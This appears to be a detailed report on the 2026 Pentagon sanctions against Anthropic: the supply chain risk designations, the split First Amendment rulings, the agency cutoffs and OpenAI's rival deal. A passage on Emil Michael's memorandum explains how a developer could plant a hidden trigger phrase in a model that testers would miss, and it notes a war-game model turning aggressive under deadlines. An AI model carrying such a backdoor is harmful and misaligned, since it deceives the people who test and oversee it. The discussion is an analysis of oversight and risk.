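Trump and Hegseth announced their orders on social media, and neither cited a law, according to *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026), which a law firm wrote for its clients. Trump gave agencies that relied on Claude, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. He threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during that time.

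| Measure | Date | What it ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | February 27 | Any use of Anthropic's technology by a federal agency, after a phase-out of up to six months |
| Hegseth's ban | February 27 | Any commercial dealings between Anthropic and companies that do business with the military |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | March 3 | Anthropic as a contractor or subcontractor on the Pentagon's national security systems |
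| Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | March 3 | Pentagon purchases of AI goods or services from Anthropic |

Hegseth's ban could have done the most damage. It applied to every "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the US military, whatever they used Claude for. A company that sewed uniforms for the Army would have had to stop using Claude to answer its customers' emails. Taken literally, the ban also covered Amazon and Google, which sell cloud services to the Pentagon and, according to Particle News, provide Anthropic with computing capacity. If they had complied, Anthropic would have had trouble running Claude for any of its customers.

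Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, published the same day, said that Hegseth had no authority to impose his ban and that a designation could affect only the use of Claude on Pentagon contracts. Government lawyers later accepted most of this argument, telling the court in California that Pentagon contractors could use Claude in work for other customers. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026), they added that the section 3252 designation did not even stop a contractor with a general license from using Claude to write software for a national security system. They eventually conceded that Hegseth's ban had no basis in statute.

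But Hegseth had not withdrawn the ban by late August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce it quietly by giving future contracts to companies that had obeyed. Mortlock and colleagues had raised the same possibility in March and advised contractors to prepare alternatives to Claude. A cautious company therefore had a reason to drop Claude even if its lawyers thought the ban was void.

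### Two laws against sabotage

Section 3252 grew out of concern in Congress in 2010 that an enemy could exploit the global supply chains through which the Pentagon bought computer technology. It allows the defense secretary to exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used in intelligence, military command or weapons. The exclusion must address the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. A counterfeit part containing hidden code would be a typical case.

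Contractors can usually contest an exclusion before it takes effect. Section 3252 doesn't give them that chance, probably because Congress expected the Pentagon to use it mainly against foreign enemies. Instead, the secretary must consult purchasing officials and determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The secretary must also tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures the Pentagon considered and why they would not work. The Pentagon's rules also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

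Hegseth told the committees that milder measures were not available, but did not discuss any, including the obvious one of ending the contract and no longer buying Claude. The risk assessment came from Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic for three months. Michael later explained that reorganizations in 2025 had made his office responsible for assessing AI suppliers, but the Pentagon had not changed its rules to match.

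Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the administrative law blog Notice & Comment describes as rarely used. The section gives a similar power to the heads of federal agencies generally and covers information technology well beyond national security systems. Its definition of risk is also broader, covering sabotage or manipulation by "any person" rather than by an adversary. Hegseth determined under this law that buying AI goods or services from Anthropic was a risk to national security, according to the court order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The act also allows wider exclusion orders, but Wiley Rein found in April that the government had not issued one against Anthropic.

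Congress wrote both laws mainly to address covert harm. Anthropic had disclosed its limits in terms that the Pentagon's suppliers had accepted and that the Pentagon had worked under for about two years. To use these laws, the Pentagon had to argue that a company that openly refused two uses might also secretly tamper with its own product. Anthropic said the government had never before publicly designated an American company in this way.

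### The threat to make Anthropic supply Claude

In February, Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to put national defense orders first. Mortlock and colleagues saw the designation as a step back from that threat, because the act could in theory have forced Anthropic to supply Claude on the government's terms.

Amodei complained that the two threats contradicted each other, and he was partly right. They were compatible as bargaining threats, because Hegseth presented them as alternatives and the Pentagon needed only one, either of which would have hurt Anthropic. But they are much harder to reconcile as judgments about the risk of sabotage. If officials feared that Anthropic might hide something malicious in a model, forcing the company to keep building models for the military would have been reckless.

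In the post that called Anthropic a security risk, Hegseth also required the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The next day, the United States began its operations against Iran and used Claude in them. The requirement therefore made more sense if the Pentagon wanted time to replace a supplier whose terms it disliked than if Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a battle.

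### What Emil Michael's memorandum claimed

Michael gave the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated Monday, March 2, one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. It contains claims about sabotage, hidden changes, a demand for an approval role, and hostility in the press, some weaker than others.

Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or "alter the behavior of the model" during a military operation if it thought someone had crossed a red line. He did not explain how the company could do this without access to the models the Pentagon was running. Michael also warned of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. But the numbers that determine how a model responds stay fixed after training, so Claude does not keep learning after Anthropic delivers it.

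The government soon moved away from the claim of battlefield sabotage. On March 17 Michael told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. Government lawyers eventually wrote that access to a deployed model was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

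The risk from a new model is more serious. Michael called AI a "black box", and nobody can inspect a large model's parameters and list everything it will do. A developer could in principle train a model to behave normally unless a prompt contained a particular phrase, and testers who never tried that phrase would miss the change. The developer would not need access afterward, because the tampering would already be in the model.

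The Pentagon had some protection against tampering with new Claude models. Before the Pentagon approves a new model, the model must pass tests that use prompts imitating real work and compare its answers with people's. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. The Pentagon also decides when to install a new model, so it could have kept the version it had already tested. In court, the government offered no evidence that the tests were inadequate, and it did not say that an audit of its existing Anthropic software had found any tampering.

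Tests still cannot rule out a hidden trigger in a model. In Kenneth Payne's war games, GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive when it faced a deadline, though nobody had planted that behavior. In January, Hegseth had also told the department to make new models available within 30 days of their public release, which leaves less time to find such behavior.

This danger exists with every AI supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and relied instead on a lack of trust in Anthropic. But a dishonest company could accept "all lawful uses" and then tamper with its model. Hegseth had made accepting that clause the condition for avoiding a designation, so it is hard to believe that tampering was his main worry when he gave the ultimatum.

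Michael's claim about an approval role rests on his account of the December meeting. He said Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call before crossing a red line. The memorandum turned this into a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations apart from its usage limits. Even if Michael's account is accurate, openly asking for a bad contract term is not sabotage.

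Michael accused Anthropic of using the talks for "public relations" and of behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Both Anthropic and the Pentagon had aired the dispute in public. But public criticism is poor evidence of planned sabotage, because a company that meant to tamper with its models in secret would be foolish to announce its objections first.

Michael wrote that the risk had grown during the negotiations from "potentially manageable" to "an unacceptable national security threat". The technology had not changed in those months. He attributed the increase to Anthropic's insistence on its terms, the approval role, the publicity, and the executive's question about a military operation. By his account, both the restrictions and the public statements counted against Anthropic. Two courts later disagreed about whether the sanctions unlawfully punished the company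 for speaking.

Michael himself kept negotiating after Hegseth signed the designations on March 3. The next day, he wrote to Amodei about new contract language, "I think we are very close here." He is unlikely to have written this to a company he expected to sabotage US forces.

### A leaked message and an offer to help

Also on March 4, The Information published a message that Amodei had written to Anthropic's staff a few hours after the sanctions began. OpenAI had just announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Amodei called the safeguards in that agreement "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said about it "straight up lies". He wrote that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, had backed AI regulation and had kept its red lines.

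Government lawyers later cited the message as a reason not to trust Anthropic. But the message cannot explain the designations, because Hegseth signed them the day before it appeared, and there is no evidence in the record that officials had already seen it.

On March 5, Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, apologized for the tone of the message and said Anthropic had not leaked it. He called it an outdated assessment that did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He said Anthropic would challenge the designation in court but would keep supplying its models to the military "at nominal cost", with help from its engineers, for as long as the transition required and the government allowed.

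This offer addressed the Pentagon's most practical fear, that it would suddenly lose Claude during a war. It was also in Anthropic's interest, because the company had been accused of endangering troops and needed to avoid appearing to abandon them.

The same day, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and networks within 180 days, by September 1. The order also required officials to write the ban into current and future contracts with defense companies.

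### Agencies and customers react

Civilian agencies acted faster than the Pentagon. Court records show that at least 13 cut off Claude or began to, most within a week of Trump's post. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access immediately. State Department staff received a message "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons, told Anthropic to stop work.

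Several of these agencies have little to do with defense, so an argument about battlefield sabotage could not justify removing Claude from their offices. Examples are the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees mortgage finance companies, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets.

Some of the cutoffs were brief. The California court suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation in late March. On April 3 the General Services Administration restored Claude to the tools and purchasing lists it runs for other agencies, according to Wiley Rein. The section 4713 designation, which was part of a separate case, stayed in force.

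After the sanctions, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth several million dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that members with no part in the dispute had lost contracts and had to rebuild products that contained Claude.

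Anthropic told the court that if all the measures stood, it would lose between 50 and 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients tied to the Pentagon. It put the total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic made these forecasts to win a court order, but the government did not rebut them.

Anthropic grew rapidly after the sanctions. Its annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion around the end of May, according to Particle News. GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for Proposed IPO* reported that a funding round valued the company at $965 billion. The government cited this growth to argue that the sanctions had not damaged Anthropic's reputation.

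Anthropic's growth suggests that it could manage without the Pentagon as a customer. Its direct agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year, which was less than 1% of its annualized revenue in February. Hegseth's ban was a much bigger threat, because it could have cost Anthropic commercial customers and computing capacity. The growth doesn't show what would have happened if contractors had obeyed the ban for a year, because the court suspended the broadest measures after a month.

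### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

The suspension did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and the removal continued. In mid-June the department announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). That was slightly ahead of an even pace, since 102 of the 180 days had passed. The figure came from the Pentagon, though, and a count of workflows does not show whether the hardest ones had been moved. Hegseth wrote that week that the Pentagon had thrown Anthropic out "forever".

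On September 3, Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, described the administration as not entirely aligned on Anthropic. Howard Lutnick is the commerce secretary. Later that month, an appeals court left the section 4713 designation in place, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

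The BBC reported in October that the Pentagon said it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". The Pentagon's change extended to the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that had used Claude during the war with Iran. The separation was never government-wide, as other agencies were meanwhile seeking access to Mythos, Anthropic's newer model.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published what the replacement cost. It had to move its work to other models during a war, and it lost access to a model that Hegseth had praised in February. Its contractors had to redesign some of their products. But the change ended the department's dependence on one supplier, which addressed the fear that Michael had described after the Venezuela raid. The department said in June that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider".

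The Pentagon could have had that benefit without the sanctions, since it was already looking for other suppliers. Ending the contract normally would have required much the same technical work, but it would have spared the Pentagon two lawsuits and contractors the uncertainty over Hegseth's ban.

### What Anthropic told investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. US companies must describe the main risks to their business in such a filing, and Anthropic included its dispute with the government. In an earlier copy of the prospectus, Anthropic warned of "material revenue losses or business disruptions" from Trump's order and the designation, according to *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Business Standard.

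Anthropic expected some of the harm to continue whatever the outcome in court. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported the company's warning of "significant reputational harm" and that customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or ask for extra protection in their contracts. This is consistent with the questions Anthropic received in March, but companies have a legal incentive to list every plausible danger, and such warnings are not estimates of likelihood.

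Anthropic also listed a more recent government action, the Commerce Department's June restrictions on exports of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company had switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. The department later lifted the restrictions. Even so, the episode may worry investors more than the loss of a Pentagon contract, because Anthropic has millions of users outside government.

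The filing links these risks to Anthropic's public statements as well as to what it refuses to sell. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes the filing's warning that the company's position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

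## Two courts on whether Anthropic was punished for speaking

Anthropic went to court over the sanctions on March 9, 2026, arguing among other things that the government was punishing it for criticizing the Pentagon. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars officials from punishing a company for its opinions, but it does not require them to buy its product on terms they dislike. Anthropic had both criticized the Pentagon and refused a contract term, so the judges had to decide which of these had caused the sanctions. In August, a judge in California decided that the government would not have imposed them without the criticism. A month later, an appeals court in Washington attributed them to the refusal.

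### Why there were two cases

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and challenges to the two designations go to different courts. A company excluded under section 4713 has 60 days to petition the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit), as Hickey explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026). Anthropic challenged the other measures in a federal trial court in San Francisco.

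| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Measures challenged | Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors, the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 designation |
| Judges | Rita Lin | Gregory Katsas, Neomi Rao and Karen LeCraft Henderson |
| Emergency ruling | March 26: suspended all three measures | April 8: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the government, 2–1 |

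The courts also work from different evidence, and neither has to follow the other. Lin considered sworn statements about what officials did and why, as a trial judge can. An appeals court reviewing an agency's decision normally relies on the file the agency compiled.

### Lin's test for retaliation

On March 26, Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which stops the government from acting while a case continues. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes her as writing that punishing Anthropic for criticizing the government in the press was "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". The government appealed on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency suspension of her order. It then complied for five months without identifying any harm from the order, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that Anthropic was an urgent threat.

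Both sides later asked Lin to decide the case without a trial, which a judge can do only when the important facts are not in dispute. In her August judgment for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, she applied the usual test for retaliation. A company has to prove that:

- it engaged in speech that the Constitution protects;
- the government's response would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing to speak;
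- the speech was a substantial motive for the response.

If the company proves all three, the government can still win by showing that it would have done the same thing anyway.

### Speech in the middle of a negotiation

The government argued that the case was only a contract dispute and involved no speech. Lin rejected this, relying on two Supreme Court decisions. In *Janus* (2018), a case about public employees' unions, the Court recognized that contract negotiations can raise matters of great public concern. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), it held that officials can violate the First Amendment by targeting a group's business relationships.

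Amodei's January essay, his New York Times interview and his February 26 statement were clearly speech on a public matter. He discussed how far a government should use AI for surveillance and killing, which concerns many people besides the two parties to the contract.

Lin also treated what Anthropic had told the Pentagon in private about its red lines, and its reasons for them, as protected speech. This part of her reasoning is less secure, because a company can't refuse a contract term without telling the customer. If the refusal itself is protected speech, almost any penalty for refusing could look like retaliation. But the public statements alone were enough to support her result.

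### Evidence that others would keep quiet

The government did not dispute that the sanctions were severe enough to discourage people from speaking, which lawyers call a "chilling effect." Anthropic expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue, and few companies would risk that to publish an essay.

Lin also cited evidence from outside Anthropic. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies said in a brief that the sanctions would chill "professional debate" about the technology's risks among the people who understand it best. Trade associations said their members feared the government could do the same to them without any "findings or process".

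These predictions came from Anthropic's supporters, and Lin did not name anyone who had kept quiet. AI company employees continued to speak publicly. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief for Anthropic in Washington in March, and hundreds of Google employees signed a letter against classified military work in April.

The danger is greater for companies, because the government can blacklist a supplier but not an engineer. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists 15 briefs on Anthropic's side, including one from 149 former judges and another from retired military officers. No large AI developer filed one in its own name, though trade associations took part. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic's competitors were afraid, because they had other reasons to stay out, including their own Pentagon contracts.

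The government pointed out that Anthropic "continues to speak freely". Lin answered that this reflected the protection her March order gave the company. In any case, the legal test concerns how an ordinary speaker would react, so a company does not lose its claim because it is harder to deter than most.

### What the officials wrote

Lin relied mainly on officials' own words to determine the government's motive. In his February 27 post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance", "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Both men announced the punishment on social media before the Pentagon had begun the formal process of justifying it. Lin thought this made little sense unless they wanted to make a public example of Anthropic.

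The posts by Trump and Hegseth are more ambiguous than Lin allowed. Both men accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military, and Lin took this to mean public pressure, partly because the private talks had been polite. But both also objected to the restrictions on Claude. Trump complained that Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to obey its "Terms of Service", and Hegseth wrote that the company's true aim was to "seize veto power" over military operations.

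Emil Michael's memorandum is better evidence for Anthropic because it was the Pentagon's formal justification for the section 3252 designation. He wrote that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat with DoW" (the Department of War), and he listed its behavior in the press among the factors that had increased the risk. Lin called such passages "direct evidence" that speech was a substantial motive. She overstated the memorandum a little when she described the publicity as its principal reason, since Michael also blamed Anthropic's contract terms and its alleged demand for an approval role. But Anthropic had to show only that speech was a substantial motive, not the main one.

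Hostile remarks don't always prove retaliation. Earlier in 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above Lin's, had ruled for the government in a case brought by a federal employees' union, even though talking points issued with an executive order contained hostile comments. Lin considered that case different because the order itself contained no hostile language and had a legitimate basis in national security. In Anthropic's case, the sanctions themselves contained the hostile language.

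### Would a quiet refusal have gone unpunished?

The government's best argument was that the publicity had made no difference. Its lawyers wrote that if Anthropic had refused the contract term without saying anything in public, the Pentagon "still would have assessed the same risk". They pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and was sanctioned only after it refused to drop its limits. They also argued that the Pentagon would not have kept negotiating after Amodei's public statements if those statements had been the problem.

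The timing partly supports them. The sanctions came on February 27, the day after Amodei published his refusal, and Lin treated this as evidence of retaliation. But that was also the deadline Hegseth had set three days earlier. He required Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" to avoid a designation, and did not ask the company to stop talking to the press.

Lin rejected the argument mainly because the government had the burden of proof. It had to show that it would have imposed the same sanctions, not merely that it could have. She gave several reasons why it had not done so:

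- The Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's limits for about two years, while granting it security clearances and praising its product.
- Officials did not describe Anthropic as untrustworthy or mention a supply chain risk until the dispute had become public. The government pointed to an earlier email in which Michael had written about trust, but he was asking Anthropic to trust the Pentagon.
- Government lawyers said the Pentagon feared secret changes to Claude whatever its contract rights were. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the sanctions by accepting the Pentagon's terms.
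- Michael kept negotiating by email while Hegseth and Trump punished the company in public. Lin concluded that officials could live with Anthropic's private position but not with its public criticism.

The alleged concession is the least convincing of these reasons. Hegseth had offered to spare Anthropic if it accepted the term, so what his lawyers wrote months later is poor evidence of what he would have done in February. The two years of cooperation are also less decisive than they look, because Hegseth's January 9 order had made "any lawful use" a rule for all suppliers. After that, Anthropic was refusing a new demand as well as keeping an old arrangement.

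Michael's "very close" email of March 4 is better evidence, because it suggests that the difference over terms was not what made Anthropic intolerable to the government. The severity of the sanctions suggests the same. The government did not explain why it would have responded to a quiet refusal by barring even mortgage regulators from using Claude, rather than just ending the contract.

The refusal was almost certainly necessary for the sanctions, since Anthropic could probably have avoided them by accepting the term. That is compatible with Lin's finding that the government had not proved the refusal would have led to sanctions this harsh without the criticism.

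### When the government is a customer

Courts give the government more freedom to respond to speech when it acts as an employer or a customer. Under a test named after *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), they weigh the government's interest in running its operations against the speaker's rights. Lin held that this test did not apply, because banning contractors from all dealings with Anthropic went far beyond managing a contract. The government's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the test does not cover such measures.

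Lin added that Anthropic would have won under the *Pickering* test too, because the sanctions went far beyond what was needed to protect against secret tampering, the interest the Pentagon had asserted. At the hearing, she had asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president. Its lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no. Lin wrote that, under settled law, the government could not.

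### Notice and the word "adversary"

Lin also ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process. The sanctions damaged the company's reputation and took away its right to compete for government work, so officials were required to disclose their evidence and let it respond before imposing them. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the section 3252 designation only after it sued. With earlier notice, it could quickly have corrected the mistaken belief that it had access to Claude on the Pentagon's systems. Lin saw no emergency that excused skipping these steps, because the Pentagon decides when to install a new model.

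The section 3252 designation also depended on Anthropic being a possible "adversary". The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Lin held that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking awkward questions or insisting on contract terms, even if this makes the Pentagon doubt its trustworthiness. Otherwise the secretary could use the law against any company he found too difficult.

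Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and refused the government's request to delay it by a week. But she rejected the company's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers between the president and Congress, and she ruled for some agencies that had taken only interim steps or no steps at all.

### The Washington court declines to intervene

The D.C. Circuit had already taken a different approach. On April 8, it refused Anthropic's request to suspend the section 4713 designation until it could decide the case. The judges compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the risk of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

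That order decided only who would bear the risk while the judges considered whether the designation was legal, and they agreed to hear the case quickly. But by describing the harm as financial, they already differed from Lin, who regarded losing a constitutional right as an irreparable injury in itself.

At the May 19 hearing, Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer to forget about the government's weakest claims, the "crazy rhetoric" and the fear that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. The Pentagon would still have a model that was "unpredictable", he said, as Axios reported in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

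That is true of every advanced model, so the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, argued that the main issue was trust. She cited an "increasingly hostile posture" in the negotiations and a "very real prospect of new red lines".

This was weak evidence that Anthropic would tamper with its models. A new red line would be another open disagreement over a contract, and the Pentagon could respond by buying from someone else. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that a customer who distrusts a model can simply stop doing business with its maker. Swingle replied that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly.

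### The ruling of September 25

Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Rao joined it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), they held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its systems, by the department or its contractors, was a risk covered by the law. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a database of civil rights cases, the majority held that Hegseth was responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology and "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the act or the Constitution.

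The majority deferred to the Pentagon on the question Lin had examined most closely, whether the fear of Anthropic had any basis. It also required less of the government. Anthropic complained afterward that the ruling lets the secretary exclude a contractor "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive". Section 4713 partly supports the government, because it does not require Anthropic to be an adversary. But the section is about tampering, and a model that behaves unpredictably because of how all such models work has not been tampered with. The majority's result therefore depends heavily on accepting the Pentagon's distrust.

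The majority attributed the designation to Anthropic's contract position, not its speech (Reason, *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). According to Anthropic, the majority found no evidence that the Pentagon had meant to retaliate. Lin had found the opposite a month earlier.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's complaint that the procedure was unfair. Section 4713 normally requires the Pentagon to notify a company and let it respond before excluding it. Hegseth had skipped this step by citing an urgent national security need, in what Anthropic called "a single conclusory sentence". By Anthropic's account, the majority treated any mistake as harmless, meaning it would not have changed the outcome.

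Henderson dissented. According to the Clearinghouse summary, she argued that Anthropic *did* fall within the act's definition of a supply chain risk. This is probably a mistake for "did not", which would fit her vote and her sharp criticism of Hegseth's decision at the May hearing. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, appointed Henderson, so the split was not simply partisan.

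### What contractors may learn from it

The Washington ruling may discourage companies from speaking, even though the majority held that speech was not the cause of the government's action against Anthropic. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors could become more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. That would be sensible, because Michael had listed publicity among his reasons for distrusting Anthropic, and the government won. A company's lawyers would probably advise it to keep the next disagreement private.

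The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in the case, called the ruling troubling. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the group argued that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. If a hard negotiation can count as a risk, suppliers may also be reluctant to ask for limits in private, which would affect contract terms as well as speech.

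### Where the two rulings conflict

The courts differed partly because they applied different laws. A judge could hold that Anthropic is not an "adversary" under section 3252 and still uphold a designation under section 4713, which doesn't use that word. The courts also reviewed different measures. The D.C. Circuit did not have to consider Hegseth's ban or Trump's order. In the California case, the breadth of those two measures made it much harder to believe that the government was worried only about tampering.

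The laws do not explain why the courts disagreed about speech. Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, and the government relied on Michael's memorandum to defend both. Lin treated Michael's complaints about the press as direct evidence of retaliation, while the D.C. Circuit majority found no retaliatory intent. The judges may have had somewhat different records, and Lin considered the designation together with the two social media posts. But it is hard to see how the same passages could show a motive for one designation and not the other.

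The rulings also conflict on fair procedure. Lin relied on the D.C. Circuit's own precedents, including an August 18 decision about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labeled a "Chinese military company". The D.C. Circuit had held that the government must normally give a company notice and a chance to respond before attaching such a label. Section 4713 also provides for advance notice, unlike section 3252. Anthropic therefore seemed to have the stronger procedural claim in Washington, but it lost there.

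These disputes stem from a disagreement about how closely judges should examine national security claims. Both courts accepted that the Pentagon deserves deference, but Lin still wanted some concrete reason to suspect Anthropic of sabotage, and found none. The D.C. Circuit majority thought it was enough that the technology was hard to predict and that the official responsible for military systems distrusted its maker. Lin's approach makes it harder for officials to disguise a punishment as a security decision, while the majority's spares the Pentagon from having to wait for proof of tampering, which might come too late.

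Lin's view that the government punished Anthropic for speaking fits the evidence better. The government included complaints about publicity in its official reasons and never convincingly explained why it would have imposed the same sanctions for a private refusal. Her argument is strongest for Trump's order and Hegseth's ban, which went well beyond the Pentagon's own purchases. It is weaker for a Pentagon decision to stop buying Claude, because officials had an obvious reason to do that once Anthropic had refused their terms.

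The government can obey both rulings. Lin's judgment allows civilian agencies to use Claude and contractors to keep doing business with Anthropic, and the D.C. Circuit's allows the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its own supply chain. Neither court disputes that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. Lin said so in both of her rulings, and Anthropic's lawyer relied on the point in Washington. If Anthropic won completely, the label and the penalties would be removed, but the Pentagon would not have to buy Claude again.

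### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Lin's judgment and earlier decisions, as Bot Mutiny reported in *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

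Anthropic's most pointed argument was that it had received "less procedural protection" than groups the government wants to designate as foreign terrorist organizations. The D.C. Circuit has required the government to give those groups notice unless officials show a specific need for secrecy or speed. Anthropic also disputed the finding that Hegseth had no wish to retaliate for its speech, quoting his words about "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "defective altruism." The Pentagon declined to comment on the case.

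Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that Anthropic would probably get a full-court rehearing, although these are uncommon. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. The judges had not announced a decision when he wrote on November 20.

By late August, the Ninth Circuit had paused the government's appeal of Lin's March injunction, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit ruled. An appeal of Lin's final judgment would be separate but would also go to the Ninth Circuit. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin while the D.C. Circuit's ruling stood, the two federal appeals courts would disagree about why the government had sanctioned Anthropic, and the Supreme Court would have more reason to take the case.

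## OpenAI's Pentagon agreement and what its wording permits

On February 27, 2026, the day the government sanctioned Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI announced red lines that included both of Anthropic's, but its contract permits use of the models for "all lawful purposes". How much the red lines restrict the Pentagon depends on a few qualifying words in the contract and on safeguards that outsiders cannot inspect.

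### From a military ban to classified networks

OpenAI's policy banned "military and warfare" uses of its technology until January 2024, according to The Intercept. In June 2025, the company accepted a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI Signs $200M Defense Department Deal*). In July, the Pentagon's AI office announced awards with the same ceiling for Anthropic, Google and xAI (CDAO, 2025).

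These contracts required all four companies to provide "risk forecasting", predicting the dangers of their future models so that the Pentagon could avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that such forecasts have been based on little evidence and that companies have a conflict of interest in making them. But the clause shows that the Pentagon wanted to hear about risks from its suppliers, at least in private.

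OpenAI kept to unclassified work at first. On February 9, 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a version of ChatGPT for the Pentagon's staff platform. The day after signing the classified deal, the company explained in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it had avoided classified work because "we did not feel that our safeguards and systems were ready".

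That was a reliability objection to OpenAI's own safeguards. But OpenAI published it only after the company believed the problem was fixed, so the objection never kept the Pentagon from something it wanted. Anthropic, by contrast, raised its reliability objection with a customer that was already using Claude and demanding fewer limits.

### A deal in three days

Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms. On February 23, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that officials would insist on the same "all lawful purposes" standard for OpenAI and Google. The Pentagon had contacted OpenAI with "a new sense of urgency", but a source said OpenAI and the Pentagon were not close to a deal.

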